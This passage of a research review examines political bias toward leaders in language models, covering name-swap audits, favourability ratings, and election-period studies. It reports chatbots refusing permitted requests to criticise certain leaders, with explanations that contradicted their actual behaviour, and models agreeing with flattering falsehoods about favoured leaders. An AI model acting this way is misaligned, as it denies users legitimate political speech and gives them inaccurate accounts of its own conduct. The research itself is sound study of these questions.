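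Scores still differed among the invented names. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's -0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. Of the ten highest-scoring names, only Dante Mirabello was obviously a man's. The ten lowest included three Vladimirs and two Borises. Vladimir Antonov and János Sárközi scored lowest, at -0.057, about a quarter of Trump's score.

This may reflect prejudice against Russian and Hungarian names, but it may also reflect associations with real politicians. "Vladimir" is the first name of Putin and Lenin, and "Sárközi" looks a lot like "Sarkozy". The researchers acknowledge that they could improve the control by checking whether the invented names are politically charged. If a model associates "Vladimir" with one famous Vladimir, the control group contains some of the effect it was meant to remove, and the comparison understates how much reputations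 matter.

The part that remained may also include label changes unrelated to anyone's reputation. Some sentences are so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any change of wording could change the label, and entropy counts those changes too.

### Sentences that should settle the answer

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, ran a much larger test. It covered 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies, and produced 1.9 billion data points, 784 million of them for politicians. The researchers used 16 open-weight models, three languages (English, Chinese and Russian) and four versions of the prompt. They left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and the newest of the 16 models dates from April 2025.

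News sentences that suit any politician are scarce, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 templates for each task, with "X" in place of the name. For each template, GPT-5.1 received a label and a few random keywords, and had to write a sentence that implied the label without stating it or mentioning real places or events. The wording alone should therefore determine the correct label. For example, "After receiving funding from the automotive lobby, X introduced legislation favoring specific corporate interests" should count as lobbying whichever politician replaces X.

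The table shows the four tasks for politicians, with the labels in order from best to worst, and the models' average F1 score on each.

| Task | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy intent | Public good, populism, lobbying | 0.837 |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative | 0.766 |
| Misconduct | Minor lapse, conflict of interest, requires investigation | 0.552 |
| Leadership | Excellent, good, bad, catastrophic | 0.471 |

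On the misconduct and leadership tasks, the models' answers matched the intended label only about half the time. The difference between "excellent" and "good" is a matter of judgment, and so is the point at which undisclosed business ties require an investigation. The wording in these tasks determines the answer much less firmly than it was intended to.

The researchers do not simply count labels. They use the probability that the model gives to each one. Every label has a weight *w*, from 1 for the worst up to 3 or 4 for the best, and the raw score of politician *e* in template *t* is the expected weight:

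*s*(*e*, *t*) = Σ_l *w_l* P(*l* | *t*, *e*).

They then compare this with the scores of all the politicians in the same template:

δ(*e*, *t*) = (*s*(*e*, *t*) − μ_t) / σ_t,

where μ_t is the average of the raw scores and σ_t their standard deviation. A politician's bias score is the average of δ over all the templates of a task, and then over the tasks.

In a leadership template, a model might give a leader probabilities of 0.10 for "excellent", 0.60 for "good", 0.25 for "bad" and 0.05 for "catastrophic". The raw score is 4(0.10) + 3(0.60) + 2(0.25) + 1(0.05) = 2.75. If the average politician scores 2.85 in that template, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the leader's δ is -2. By this measure the leader is far below the average politician, although the difference is a tenth of a point on a four-point scale and the most probable label may be "good" for everybody.

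The formula sets the average politician's score to zero, so the audit can show that models treat one leader worse than another, but not that they are negative about politicians in general. The score also does not measure the absolute size of the effect. If every name moved a model's raw scores half as much, σ_t would also halve and δ would not change. A high or low score after averaging means that the name shifts scores in the same direction across many templates.

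To check whether sentences written by a language model produce similar scores to real ones, the researchers masked the names in existing collections of real text, generated a synthetic counterpart for each collection, and computed scores from both. For politicians in news sentences, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93 for Llama 3 70B in English, and at between 0.70 and 0.98 across the seven models and three languages they list. For tweets about politicians, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.

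These figures are high, but the comparison has limits. GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the real sentences to remove details such as sex or place. For politicians, the comparison covered only sentiment and stance, not the leadership, misconduct and policy tasks. It also used single sentences, and the researchers do not know whether a name would have a weaker or stronger effect in a full article.

### Famous leaders at both ends

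The most extreme politicians, over all tasks, models, languages and prompts, were these.

| Highest | Score | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.55 | Donald Trump | -0.87 |
| Alexei Navalny | +0.50 | Silvio Berlusconi | -0.63 |
| Joe Biden | +0.37 | Marine Le Pen | -0.52 |
| Caroline Lucas | +0.32 | Vladimir Zhirinovsky | -0.45 |
| Jeremy Corbyn | +0.31 | Viktor Yanukovych | -0.45 |

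Trump's score cannot be compared with the -0.23 he received in 2025 because the two audits use different units, but he is well below the average in both.

Being mentioned often is not enough to make a name negative. Biden and Trump are both American presidents with enormous press coverage, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Elbouanani and colleagues also list Hillary Clinton and Ursula von der Leyen among the politicians with positive scores, although "Hillary" was among the ten most negative first names in every GPT-2 list from the 2020 experiment. These results do not contradict each other, because the two tests differ in almost every respect (first name or full name, free writing or classification, old models or newer ones), but they show that a politician can be a negative signal in one test and a positive one in another.

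Navalny's score is harder to explain with the simplest version of the theory, in which a name takes on the tone of the words around it. News about the Russian opposition leader was mostly about his poisoning, trials, imprisonment and death, so if only tone mattered, his name should be near the bottom of the list. It is second from the top, which suggests that the models have learned to distinguish writers' opinions of him from the bad things that happened to him.

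Heavy coverage probably makes a model's associations with a politician more definite, and the tone of that coverage probably determines whether they are positive or negative. Neither audit tested this. Testing it would require measuring how the training text portrays each politician and comparing that with the scores.

The group averages given earlier, +0.040 for the left and centre and -0.052 for the right and far right, are tiny by comparison. The gap between them is still large relative to the usual spread between politicians. The paper reports an effect size of 0.961, so the gap is nearly one standard deviation within the groups, and that standard deviation must be about 0.1. So most names had little consistent effect in either direction. Trump is far outside that range, but a member of his party about whom the models have learned little would probably fall within it.

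Sex has a similar effect, with an average of +0.075 for women and -0.019 for men, but it would explain only roughly a tenth of the gap between left and right. Women make up about 23% of the groups with the positive average and 13% of the right and far right. With a difference of 0.094 between the sexes, that imbalance would create a party gap of about 0.01.

### Leadership, populism and knowledge

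Averaging across tasks hides differences between them. On policy intent, far-right politicians averaged -0.131, against +0.017 for everyone else. On leadership, they averaged slightly higher than the others, at +0.017 against -0.003. The reversal is small and comes from the task on which the models agreed least with the intended labels, but it shows that the models do not apply one fixed penalty to the far right.

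The leadership task also had the widest gap between the sexes. Its top ten, mentioned earlier, were all women, whereas the top five across all four tasks includes three men.

The result on policy intent shows how hard it is to separate bias from knowledge. The models tended to choose the label "populism" for far-right politicians, and the scoring treats "populism" as worse than "public good". Yet many political scientists, and some far-right politicians, use the word as a plain description. A model that has learned this usage and relies on it to label an ambiguous sentence is using accurate information about parties, but it is also failing at the task, which was to classify the policy in the sentence.

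Elbouanani and colleagues write that the differences may reflect associations, stereotypes or something like knowledge of the world, and that nobody should read the scores as judgements of the politicians. But the design narrows the question, because the templates supply a reason for one particular label. If X took money from the car lobby and then wrote a law in its favour, the correct label is the same whether X is Ardern or Trump. A misconduct template is more open to the Hitler and Gandhi objection, since a politician's record of undisclosed deals is a reason to investigate a new one.

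These differences appear to cause few wrong answers. The models' F1 scores for individual politicians were mostly close to the average. Navalny had one of the clearest drops, at -0.03, and no politician was more than 0.007 above the average. Leaders at both ends of the scale did worse than the rest. Navalny, Ardern, Clinton, von der Leyen, Trump and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro were each in the bottom quarter for accuracy in more than 45% of the tested combinations. A favourable reputation therefore leads to mistakes too, as one would expect if the name is overriding the text.

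When the researchers replaced every name with "X", accuracy did not change significantly. This is the best available guide to the effect's practical size in these templates, and it suggests that names usually shift the probabilities without changing the label. As with toxicity scores, small shifts could still matter to a study that averages thousands of verdicts about one leader. Both audits also tested only labelling, so they provide little evidence of how a chatbot would describe the same leaders in its own words.

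### Politicians who receive the same labels

The 2025 audit also compared how similarly the models treat different politicians. For each pair, the researchers compared the two politicians' labels across all the sentences and models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match exactly. Joe Biden and Kamala Harris had a similarity of 0.90. Pairs of allies from different countries were about as similar: the social democrats Pedro Sánchez of Spain and Olaf Scholz of Germany (0.92), and the left-wingers Jean-Luc Mélenchon of France and Jeremy Corbyn of Britain (0.89). The prominent figures split into two blocks, which the researchers describe as leaders of liberal democracies and leaders with authoritarian tendencies.

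They take this as evidence that the models have an internal representation of each politician. That interpretation is consistent with the probes described earlier, which could be used to predict a politician's position from a model's activity. But a similarity of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every politician appeared in the same 450 sentences and the wording decides most of the labels. Even two politicians with nothing in common would have fairly similar patterns.

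The larger test, however, showed no clear clusters by political position among all 984 politicians in the 2026 audit, most of whom are much less famous than Biden. Instead, small clusters of Japanese, Ukrainian and Russian politicians appeared, each with members from several political camps. The most similar pairs nearly always had the same or similar first names. Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar had the highest similarity overall, followed by Jacek Ozdoba and Jacek Żalek. With Russian prompts, Claire Hanna was paired with Clare Daly.

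Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that a model without a clear impression of a politician relies on the name itself. Some of the famous pairs persisted, including Corbyn and Mélenchon, and the researchers also mention Trump and Maduro. The two results are reasonably consistent with models judging well-known leaders as individuals and little-known ones partly by their names. This could affect a local politician named Donald, for example, but the audit did not test whether such a person's score moves towards that of a famous namesake.

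### Language, size and later training

In the 2025 audit, the lean by party was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in larger models. In Arabic, for example, Llama 3 70B showed a significant bias against far-right politicians, while Llama 3 8B did not. The larger models' labels also varied less between languages.

The 2026 audit compares such conditions by bias magnitude, the average absolute bias score. The figures below cover politicians, countries and companies together. The researchers call an effect size below 0.2 negligible and one between 0.2 and 0.5 small.

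| Comparison | Bias magnitude | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| English / Chinese / Russian | 0.203 / 0.085 / 0.088 | not given |
| Larger / smaller models | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.293 |
| Prompt with / without examples | 0.092 / 0.074 | 0.184 |
| Labels as numbers / words | 0.088 / 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Newer / older Qwen models | 0.217 / 0.182 | 0.054 |

Language made by far the biggest difference, but right-wing politicians scored lower in all three languages. The scores leave out the absolute size of the effect, so names had a more consistent influence in English and in the larger models, but not necessarily a stronger one.

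The researchers attribute this pattern to the models having learned mostly from English text and carrying its judgements over into other languages. Results from a model called Aya give this some support. Aya was trained for many languages, largely on data translated from English, and it showed a stronger lean in Arabic, Russian and Chinese than the other models did. Prompting in Russian also did not help Russian entities, whose average was -0.031 in Russian and 0.001 in English, a negligible difference. Another possible explanation is that the models may be worse at recognising a politician whose name is in another script. They classified sentences about politicians less accurately in Russian (an F1 of 0.683) and Chinese (0.640) than in English (0.726).

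The effect of instruction tuning is the least certain finding. The 2026 paper's abstract states that it reduces bias, and the text gives bias magnitudes of 0.346 for instruction-tuned models and 0.432 for base models. But the latest version gives the same two numbers for the variance of scores between languages, so at least one of the pairs must be a mistake. The numbers are probably the variances, because they are closer to the paper's other figures for differences between languages (0.246 and 0.375) than to the other bias magnitudes in the table, none of which is above 0.22. Even if they are bias magnitudes, the reported effect size for the reduction is 0.086, which is negligible.

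One sentence adds to the confusion by calling the bias in base models "attenuated", which would mean that instruction tuning *increases* it. But in an appendix, the base versions of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B deviated from neutral more than their tuned versions, while Llama 3 8B stayed close to zero with or without tuning. The Qwen3 comparison is probably the most reliable of these, because it compares each base model with its own tuned version. It suggests that instruction tuning can weaken a lean the base model already has. There is no sign that tuning reversed the lean in any model family, and the printed numbers are not enough to estimate how much it weakened.

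## What chatbots write about leaders

In the audits of swapped names, models only labelled sentences written by someone else. People more often ask a chatbot to describe a leader, judge the leader's performance or help write something about them. The name should affect these answers, since an accurate description of Stalin should not read like one of Jacinda Ardern. Tests of chatbots' own writing therefore measure favourability, which is how positively a model describes or rates a leader, and low favourability is not by itself a mistake.

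### Turning a description into a number

To compare thousands of descriptions, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, had each model rate the descriptions it wrote. They first gave a model a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then pasted the answer into a new conversation with the same model and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The first request doesn't mention opinions, so the description should resemble what an ordinary user would get. In their example, Claude rated its description of Snowden "neutral".

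In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2025) had 20 chat models write texts on 290 presidents, senators, governors, judges, journalists and Western leaders. Each model received 15 neutral requests per person, for a total of about 87,000 texts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each text's attitude to the person as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).

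Survey-style tests don't need a grader, because the model rates the leader directly in response to questions such as "Do you approve or disapprove of ...?" But few users ask a chatbot to fill in an opinion poll, and a model that has to choose between fixed answers may give an answer that it would hedge or avoid in conversation.

When a model does the grading, its own associations with the name can affect the result. The gap that a study reports between two groups of politicians is then a sum:

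measured gap = gap in the writing + gap in the grading.

Suppose a chatbot writes equally warmly about left-wing and right-wing politicians, and its texts about both deserve a score of +0.30. If the grader marks texts about right-wing politicians 0.05 lower, the study will report a 0.05 lean against them that isn't in the chatbot's writing.

GPT-4o-mini, the grader in Rozado's report, may have biased the results. It was one of the seven models in the 2025 audit of news sentences, all of which gave right-wing politicians more negative labels on average. The grader probably doesn't explain Rozado's whole result, because it had several sentences about a person to judge rather than one borderline sentence. Rozado also included one model trained to be left-wing and another trained to be right-wing, and the grader's labels for their texts matched their training. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini can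 detect a difference in the writing, but not that it has no lean of its own.

Having a model grade its own texts can also hide a bias. If the model has learned to treat praise of a leader as plain fact, it may write praise and then label it "neutral". Self-grading could therefore make models look more alike than they are. A grader's reaction to names could also exaggerate the differences between politicians. Researchers could check for both problems by having people grade a sample of the texts, or by replacing the name with "X" before grading. Replacing the name works less well for long texts, because a biography of Trump is recognisable without his name.

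### Left and right, East and West

Rozado found that the chat models generally wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones. The tone also varied more among the right-of-centre figures. This wider variation would fit the classification audits, in which a few prominent right-wing leaders scored far below the average while most politicians were close to it. Such a pattern can produce the same party average as a mild penalty on everyone in the party.

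The 290 people also have different records. Some have criminal convictions or left office in disgrace, and an answer to a request for "the most important facts" should mention that. Rozado tested the differences in sentiment at a significance threshold of 0.01, which can rule out chance as the explanation, but not differences in the politicians' records or bias in the grader.

Buyl and colleagues did not decide in advance which political divisions mattered. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 people from recent history, each model in one or more of the six official languages of the United Nations. They checked each description against the person's Wikipedia summary, partly to make sure the model had not confused two people. They also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and computed how favourably each model in each language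 described the people with each of the 61 tags.

In a statistical analysis of these averages, one dimension, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Models prompted in English, French and Spanish tended towards the progressive end, and models prompted in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. A second dimension, from criticism of China to support for free markets and a world with several centres of power, accounted for 11.3%.

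The contrast was sharpest when models wrote in the language of their country of origin. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same politician can therefore have a positive association in one chatbot and a negative one in another, which suggests that the association does not depend only on the politician's conduct.

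The paper's title attributes these differences to the models' creators, but the evidence does not show how a creator's views would get into a model. A company in Beijing may choose training text that suits its outlook, or it may use whatever Chinese text is available. The regional comparisons also rest on few models. Only two of the 19, Jais (30 billion parameters) and Silma (9 billion), came from Arab countries, and they were the most extreme. Both were also fairly small, so their size may explain part of the apparent regional difference.

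### An approval rating for every head of government

For *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) adapted 39 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, the American National Election Studies and the Eurobarometer. Some were about approval of the leader or the leader's economic policy, and others were about whether the leader could get things done or evoked fear. They put every question to eight models about the leaders of 197 states, in English and in Mandarin.

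Each answer *x* is on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers convert it to a scale from -1 to +1 with

*s* = (*x* − 2.5) / 1.5,

and the leader's FavScore is the average of *s* over the 39 questions. One step on the original scale, say from "disapprove" to "approve", equals 0.67 on the new one. The researchers then averaged the scores for leaders of democracies and of authoritarian states, using a standard classification of regimes.

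| Model | English: authoritarian | English: democratic | Mandarin: authoritarian | Mandarin: democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | -0.15 | -0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | -0.05 | 0.19 | -0.01 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
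| Qwen3-235B | -0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | -0.21 | -0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Every model rated democratic leaders higher on average in both languages, but the preference was not strong. In English the average gap was about 0.17, roughly a quarter of a step on the four-point scale. Claude and Grok refused many of the questions, so their scores are less reliable.

All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, by about 0.17 on average. Six also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin, and the average rise for democratic leaders was about 0.10. Much of the change therefore seems to be a general increase in approval in Mandarin, whoever the leader is. The gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders shrank in six models, most in Ministral and DeepSeek, and grew slightly in Gemini and Grok. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that Mandarin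 training text may contain more state-aligned content, or that the translated questions may blur political differences.

An average score for democratic leaders is a poor guide to the score of any one of them. The group includes Emmanuel Macron, Donald Trump and the prime ministers of small island states, so a model can favour democratic leaders on average and still give Trump a low score.

In the same study, the models also answered the question "Who is a [nationality] role model?" for 222 nationalities. The question does not mention politics, but in English, 38% of the people they named were political figures, and 36% of those figures were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45% and 42%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named Fidel Castro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named Bashar al-Assad. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the models often interpret "role model" as "important historical figure".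 When the researchers defined the term as someone who does good, the models named authoritarian figures less often but still named some. A model can name a leader as a role model even if it rates that leader poorly in a survey, perhaps because fame affects which names it retrieves more than how it rates them.

### Six leaders and twelve false claims

In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues tested whether chatbots favour the leaders of their makers' home countries, such as Xi Jinping for DeepSeek and Macron for the French company Mistral (*Do language models favor their home countries?*, 2025). They asked DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

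All four models rated Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky positively, and Trump and Vladimir Putin negatively. All except DeepSeek also rated Xi negatively. Even DeepSeek rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and it consistently rated Macron above him. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok gave the lowest ratings overall but rated Zelensky very positively, although xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was publicly attacking him at the time.

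These results suggest that the main influence is training text rather than the maker's wishes, with some exceptions. DeepSeek rated Xi and Putin higher than the Western models did, and it rated Xi higher in Chinese than in English. When it discussed Xi, its intermediate reasoning also referred to avoiding China's domestic policies, and one of the answers that followed pledged to "resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". This looks more like the result of deliberate training than of newspaper coverage, although a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what caused its answer.

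Chang, Weener and colleagues then tested whether favourability affects which false claims a model accepts. For each leader, they took one flattering and one damaging falsehood from fact-checking websites. The flattering falsehoods included the claims that Trump did not lose the 2020 election and that Putin rides bears. The damaging ones included the claims that Zelensky spends millions on luxury goods and that Biden committed voter fraud.

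Before asking about the claims, the researchers told the model how favourably it viewed the leader, from 1 to 5. As the assigned favourability rose, DeepSeek and GPT-4o both agreed more with the flattering claims. The effect on damaging claims was less regular. DeepSeek generally agreed with them less as favourability rose, but its disagreement with those about Macron and Xi hardly changed. GPT-4o's agreement with damaging claims depended only weakly on the assigned favourability. The researchers suggest that safety training against abusive content makes models more resistant to attacks on people than to flattery.

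The researchers assigned the attitude in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that a model's own favourability has this effect. A model told to admire Putin that then agrees he rides bears may only be playing the assigned role. A stronger test would measure how a model rates many leaders without such instructions, then check in separate conversations whether it accepts more flattering falsehoods about those it rates highly. Until someone does this, the link between a chatbot's ordinary ratings and its factual errors is a plausible guess.

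### Refusing to criticise

The surveys suggest that authoritarian leaders get worse treatment, but a study of requests for criticism, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), found the opposite. It tested ten models from six companies, including one of Meta's, in March 2026, using requests sent in English from an address in Australia. The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust.

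The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each, it asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about a named leader, an office such as "the King", a governing institution, and the government as a whole. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. A flyer or limerick without criticism also counted as a refusal.

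The Board used classifiers to identify refusals, and the classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390 responses. Grading is less of a problem here because it is much easier to judge whether a model wrote the flyer than whether a biography is slightly cold. The small number of countries is a bigger limitation. After adjusting for differences between models and countries, the Board estimated that restrictive laws multiplied the odds of a refusal by 8.6, but the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.

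The overall rates combine named leaders with offices, institutions and governments. For three models, the Oversight Board also reports how often they refused to write a flyer against a particular leader. Each model received each request five times.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
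| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni (Cambodia) | not given | 5 | 5 |

(The Board calls the first model Claude Sonnet 4, after its generation.) The models' explanations did not match what they did. Claude refused to write the flyer against Erdoğan and said the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Trump.

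Restrictive laws do not explain every case. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and Claude usually refused to criticise its president. Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Perhaps the models respond to how sensitive a subject seems in their training text, which would explain the refusals about both Taiwan and the Thai monarchy. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

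The pattern also varied between companies and between models from the same company. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for flyers or poems. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests about permissive countries and 24% about restrictive ones. The average difference comes from the other models, so it isn't a general property of chatbots.

### Liking a leader less and criticising less

Llama 4 Maverick appears in both this study and the FavScore study. In English, it rated democratic leaders more favourably than authoritarian ones, with average FavScores of 0.21 and 0.06. But it was also more willing to criticise the authorities in permissive countries, refusing none of those requests and 30% of those about restrictive countries.

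The two findings are compatible because favourability differs from willingness to criticise, which is whether the model will write an attack when a user asks for one. Training can make a model refuse such requests for reasons unrelated to the leader's merits. For example, a model may have learned that Thailand imprisons people for insulting the king. That could make it describe the Thai government more negatively and also make it more likely to refuse to write a flyer against the king.

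In its study, the Oversight Board asked models for a yes or no on whether to support each authority and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The models were more likely to recommend supporting authorities in permissive countries, but they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against authorities in restrictive ones. Llama never recommended supporting an authority in any of the five restrictive countries, usually citing human rights, but it advised against protesting in all five.

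The Board's coding counts advice against protest as favourable to the government, but much of that advice seems to be a warning about danger. Of the 232 answers that found no good reason to protest in restrictive countries, 133 (57%) mentioned risk in the model's reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive countries. When a model has to answer yes or no, a warning about prison can therefore be counted as approval of the government.

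Some answers look like favouritism. DeepSeek-V3 gave favourable answers to all 60 questions about China's leaders and institutions, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model, did so for 84% of 56 questions. Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it does not approve of every government with restrictive laws. Grok 4 Fast was unfavourable about almost every country, including Chile, the United States, China and Turkey, but about half its answers about Taiwan were favourable. When a model is unfavourable about nearly all leaders, a low score for one of them is little evidence of bias against that leader in particular.

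Refusals can also distort later research. If someone collected political flyers written by chatbots and counted the attacks on each leader, Trump's name would appear to have much more negative associations than Xi's. Part of that difference would come from which requests the models had accepted.

### Speaking as a leader

A chatbot can also write in a leader's voice. In the main early test of this, *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as various named people and scored more than half a million outputs for toxicity. Toxicity rose by as much as six times, depending on the person. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so the figure is of historical interest.

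The experiment shows that a name can change how a model writes even when the text is about something else, but it does not measure the model's attitude to the person. A rude imitation may be a hostile caricature of a courteous politician or an accurate imitation of one known for insults. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare the imitation with the politician's real speeches. They would also need to compare politicians who speak in a similar way, since otherwise the toxicity score mainly measures how the politicians themselves talk.

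### Answers that change over time

Most of these studies tested each model over a few days. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and Stanford, instead questioned 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions and worded each one 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the models gave more than 16 million answers.

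In one group of questions, the researchers asked chatbots, "Which candidate is most [trait]?" GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each answer pointed to Trump, Kamala Harris, Biden, somebody else or nobody. The researchers then dropped the scores for "somebody else" and "nobody" and scaled the candidates' scores to total 100. Trump had high shares for "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", but also for "charismatic". Harris had high shares for "compassionate" and "honorable". Trump and Harris were about level on "competent", "trustworthy", "likable" and "weak".

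The shares are incomplete because the models often declined to choose a candidate. For every trait, more than 40% of the score went to "other" or "unsure", and the rate was especially high for "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical". No candidate stood out as weak, despite extensive public discussion of Biden's age. Cen and colleagues suspect that safety training discouraged the models from attaching such words to candidates. If so, a model can avoid using a negative word for a candidate even when the word often appeared near the candidate's name in its training text.

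After Harris became the Democratic nominee on 5 August, Biden's share fell for every trait except "incompetent". Most of what he lost on "compassionate", "charismatic" and "likable" went to Harris, as one might expect for a candidate of the same party, but most of what he lost on "competent", "decisive" and "trustworthy" went to Trump.

Part of this shift comes from how the shares are calculated. If Trump and Harris each have a raw score of 0.2 and Biden has 0.1, their shares are 40, 40 and 20. If Biden's score drops to zero, the others rise to 50 each, even though the models' answers about them have not changed. But this effect alone would divide Biden's share in proportion to the other two scores. Trump and Harris were about level on "competent" and "trustworthy", so a transfer mostly to Trump suggests that the answers also changed. Cen and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute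 the change to the nomination, because much else happened in those months. The study period before the nomination was also only two weeks long.

Some models could search the internet, so their answers could follow the news. But answers also changed in models without internet access, sometimes after the company had announced an update and sometimes for no known reason. One model first explained its forecast of Harris's popularity by citing "a net unfavorable rating", and later by citing "the challenges she faces in public perception". The later wording is slightly kinder to Harris, and testing the model only once would not have revealed the change.

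A chatbot's answers can also depend on who is asking. All the models the researchers examined gave somewhat different answers when the question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". GPT-4o was most sensitive to the user's party. Most tests include no information about the user, so they may not capture what a committed supporter or opponent of a leader would read.

The difficulty of interpreting a single test became a public issue in September 2026. The Media Research Center, a conservative American advocacy group that campaigns against what it sees as falsehoods and censorship in media and technology, reported that AI models count Trump among the greatest threats to democracy. *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler* (Pariseau, 2026) described the models as placing him "just a small step below Hitler". OpenAI replied that this "shouldn't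 happen and is not how the model is trained to behave", and that ChatGPT is objective by default. ChatGPT gave different results after Fox News asked about the test, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT pivots after previously putting Trump alongside Putin as top threats* (Flood, 2026).

The group has an interest in finding bias against Trump, but its result is consistent with the academic tests, in which he repeatedly scored low. However, the group asked for a ranking of threats to democracy, which has to put somebody near the top and invites comparisons with dictators that a request for basic facts would not.

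The answers may have changed after the inquiry because OpenAI corrected the model, because an unrelated update altered them, or because they vary from one attempt to the next. To tell which explanation is right, a tester would need many answers to the same question from before and after the inquiry, along with answers about other leaders. If only the answers about Trump had changed, a targeted correction would be the most likely explanation.

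## Which stage of training produces the association

A chatbot's cold description of a leader could come from its original training text, its later tuning, an instruction the company adds to every conversation, or a web page it just fetched. A test of the finished chatbot measures the combined effect of all these. Buyl and colleagues point out that a model's region of origin affects its training text, supported languages and moderation rules all at once, and that outsiders have difficulty separating these effects.

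To identify the cause, researchers have to change one stage, keep the others the same and check whether the output changes. This is simple for instructions and fetched pages, which anyone running the model can switch off. It is much harder for the original training text, because changing it means training the model again. Most studies of that stage therefore compare existing text with existing models, train an existing model a little further, or build small models from scratch.

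### The tone of the original text

Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, studied the English Wikipedia, which many developers have used for training. He collected paragraphs that mentioned any of 1,628 terms, mostly names of politicians, judges and journalists, and had GPT-3.5 label each paragraph's sentiment toward the person named. The paragraphs were somewhat more negative about right-of-centre figures. This held for American presidents, members of Congress, governors and Supreme Court justices, and for the prime ministers of Western countries, but the difference for British members of parliament was negligible.

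GPT-3.5, the grader, may have contributed to the gap, since it recognised one stance towards Trump much better than the other in the stance-detection test described earlier. Rozado also used word2vec, an older technique that needs no grader and gives each word one fixed vector based on its neighbours. When he trained it on Wikipedia alone, the names of right-of-centre figures generally lay closer to negative words. As with word counts, though, closeness to a negative word doesn't necessarily mean criticism.

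Rozado then measured the same distances in OpenAI's embeddings and found a mild-to-moderate correlation with those from Wikipedia, though in City Journal he called the similarity slight. OpenAI's models cannot have influenced Wikipedia articles written before the models existed. But Rozado acknowledges that something else could have shaped both Wikipedia and the embeddings. For example, if a governor is indicted, newspapers report it and Wikipedia's editors summarise the reports. A model trained only on the newspapers would then have associations similar to Wikipedia's, even though Wikipedia was not in its training data.

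Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, avoided some guesswork by choosing three models whose training text is public. They used language models to label samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

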